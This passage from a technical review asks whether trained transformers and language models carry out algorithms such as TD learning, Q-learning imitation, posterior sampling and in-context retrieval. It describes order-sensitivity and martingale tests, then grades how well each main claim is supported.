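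Longer histories can also reveal differences that are not visible in short ones. Wu and colleagues trained one transformer to imitate Q-learning and another to imitate the exploration algorithm UCB. When they doubled the length of the histories, the distance between the Q-learning model and the algorithm it imitated grew by 0.051, compared with 0.010 for the UCB model. UCB needs only counts and sums, which attention can compute in parallel, whereas each Q-learning update can depend on earlier ones.

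Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their main test "does not identify a unique internal algorithm." In the eight-episode example, for instance, batch TD and a double lookup give the same answer regardless of the order of the episodes. If two algorithms give the same answer on every possible history, no choice of histories can distinguish them.

### Testing for posterior sampling

A property that every member of a family of algorithms must have can rule out the whole family at once. Chen and colleagues used this approach to ask whether decision-pretrained transformers perform posterior sampling. Such a sampler draws one possible task in proportion to its probability given the history and acts optimally for it. Chen and colleagues use a broader definition that allows any fixed rule $K$ for acting once the task $\theta$ is known:

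$$\pi(a\mid D)=\int K(a\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

Here $D$ is the history and $p(\theta\mid D)$ is the updated probability of each task. The network only has to choose actions as if it represented these probabilities explicitly.

The networks' sensitivity to altered histories counts against posterior sampling. In a bandit with normally distributed rewards and known noise, the posterior depends only on the number of pulls and the total reward for each arm. Chen and colleagues sorted the past pulls by reward and replaced individual rewards without changing any arm's total. Neither change would have affected a posterior sampler.

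A posterior sampler must also satisfy the martingale property, which means that its choice probabilities stay the same on average across futures simulated from its own predictions. If it now chooses an arm 60% of the time, it must still choose that arm 60% of the time on average after many such simulations. The original network predicts only actions, so the researchers trained two variants that also predict rewards. One failed this test in every setting, and the other failed in all but two.

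A change to the architecture then removed the networks' sensitivity to order, so sorting the history no longer had any effect. The redesigned networks still failed the other tests, so order sensitivity does not explain all of the failures.

Many of the p-values were below $10^{-300}$, which is strong evidence that the networks are not exact posterior samplers. But with 5,000 samples in each test, even a small difference can be highly significant, so the p-values don't show how far the networks are from exact posterior sampling.

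A similar test could rule out batch TD. Batch TD sums over all the steps in the history, so their order should not affect its estimates. If reordering complete steps changed a network's estimates, the network could not be running exact batch TD, though it might be running an online version. Unchanged estimates would not confirm batch TD, since a double lookup would give the same result.

### How the main claims fare

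By these standards, the main claims for TD learning and for retrieval have different levels of support:

- Small value-prediction networks run TD learning: strongly supported, because their learned weights match weights that perform the update.
- Llama 3 70B runs TD learning: not established, because no experiment has changed one value estimate and found the predicted change in another.
- Language models retrieve arbitrary labels: well supported for short lists of examples, because changing what the reader heads copy changes the answer as predicted.
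- Fang and Rajan's tree-maze network retrieves stored results: supported for its final choice, but only probes support the account of how it computes those results.
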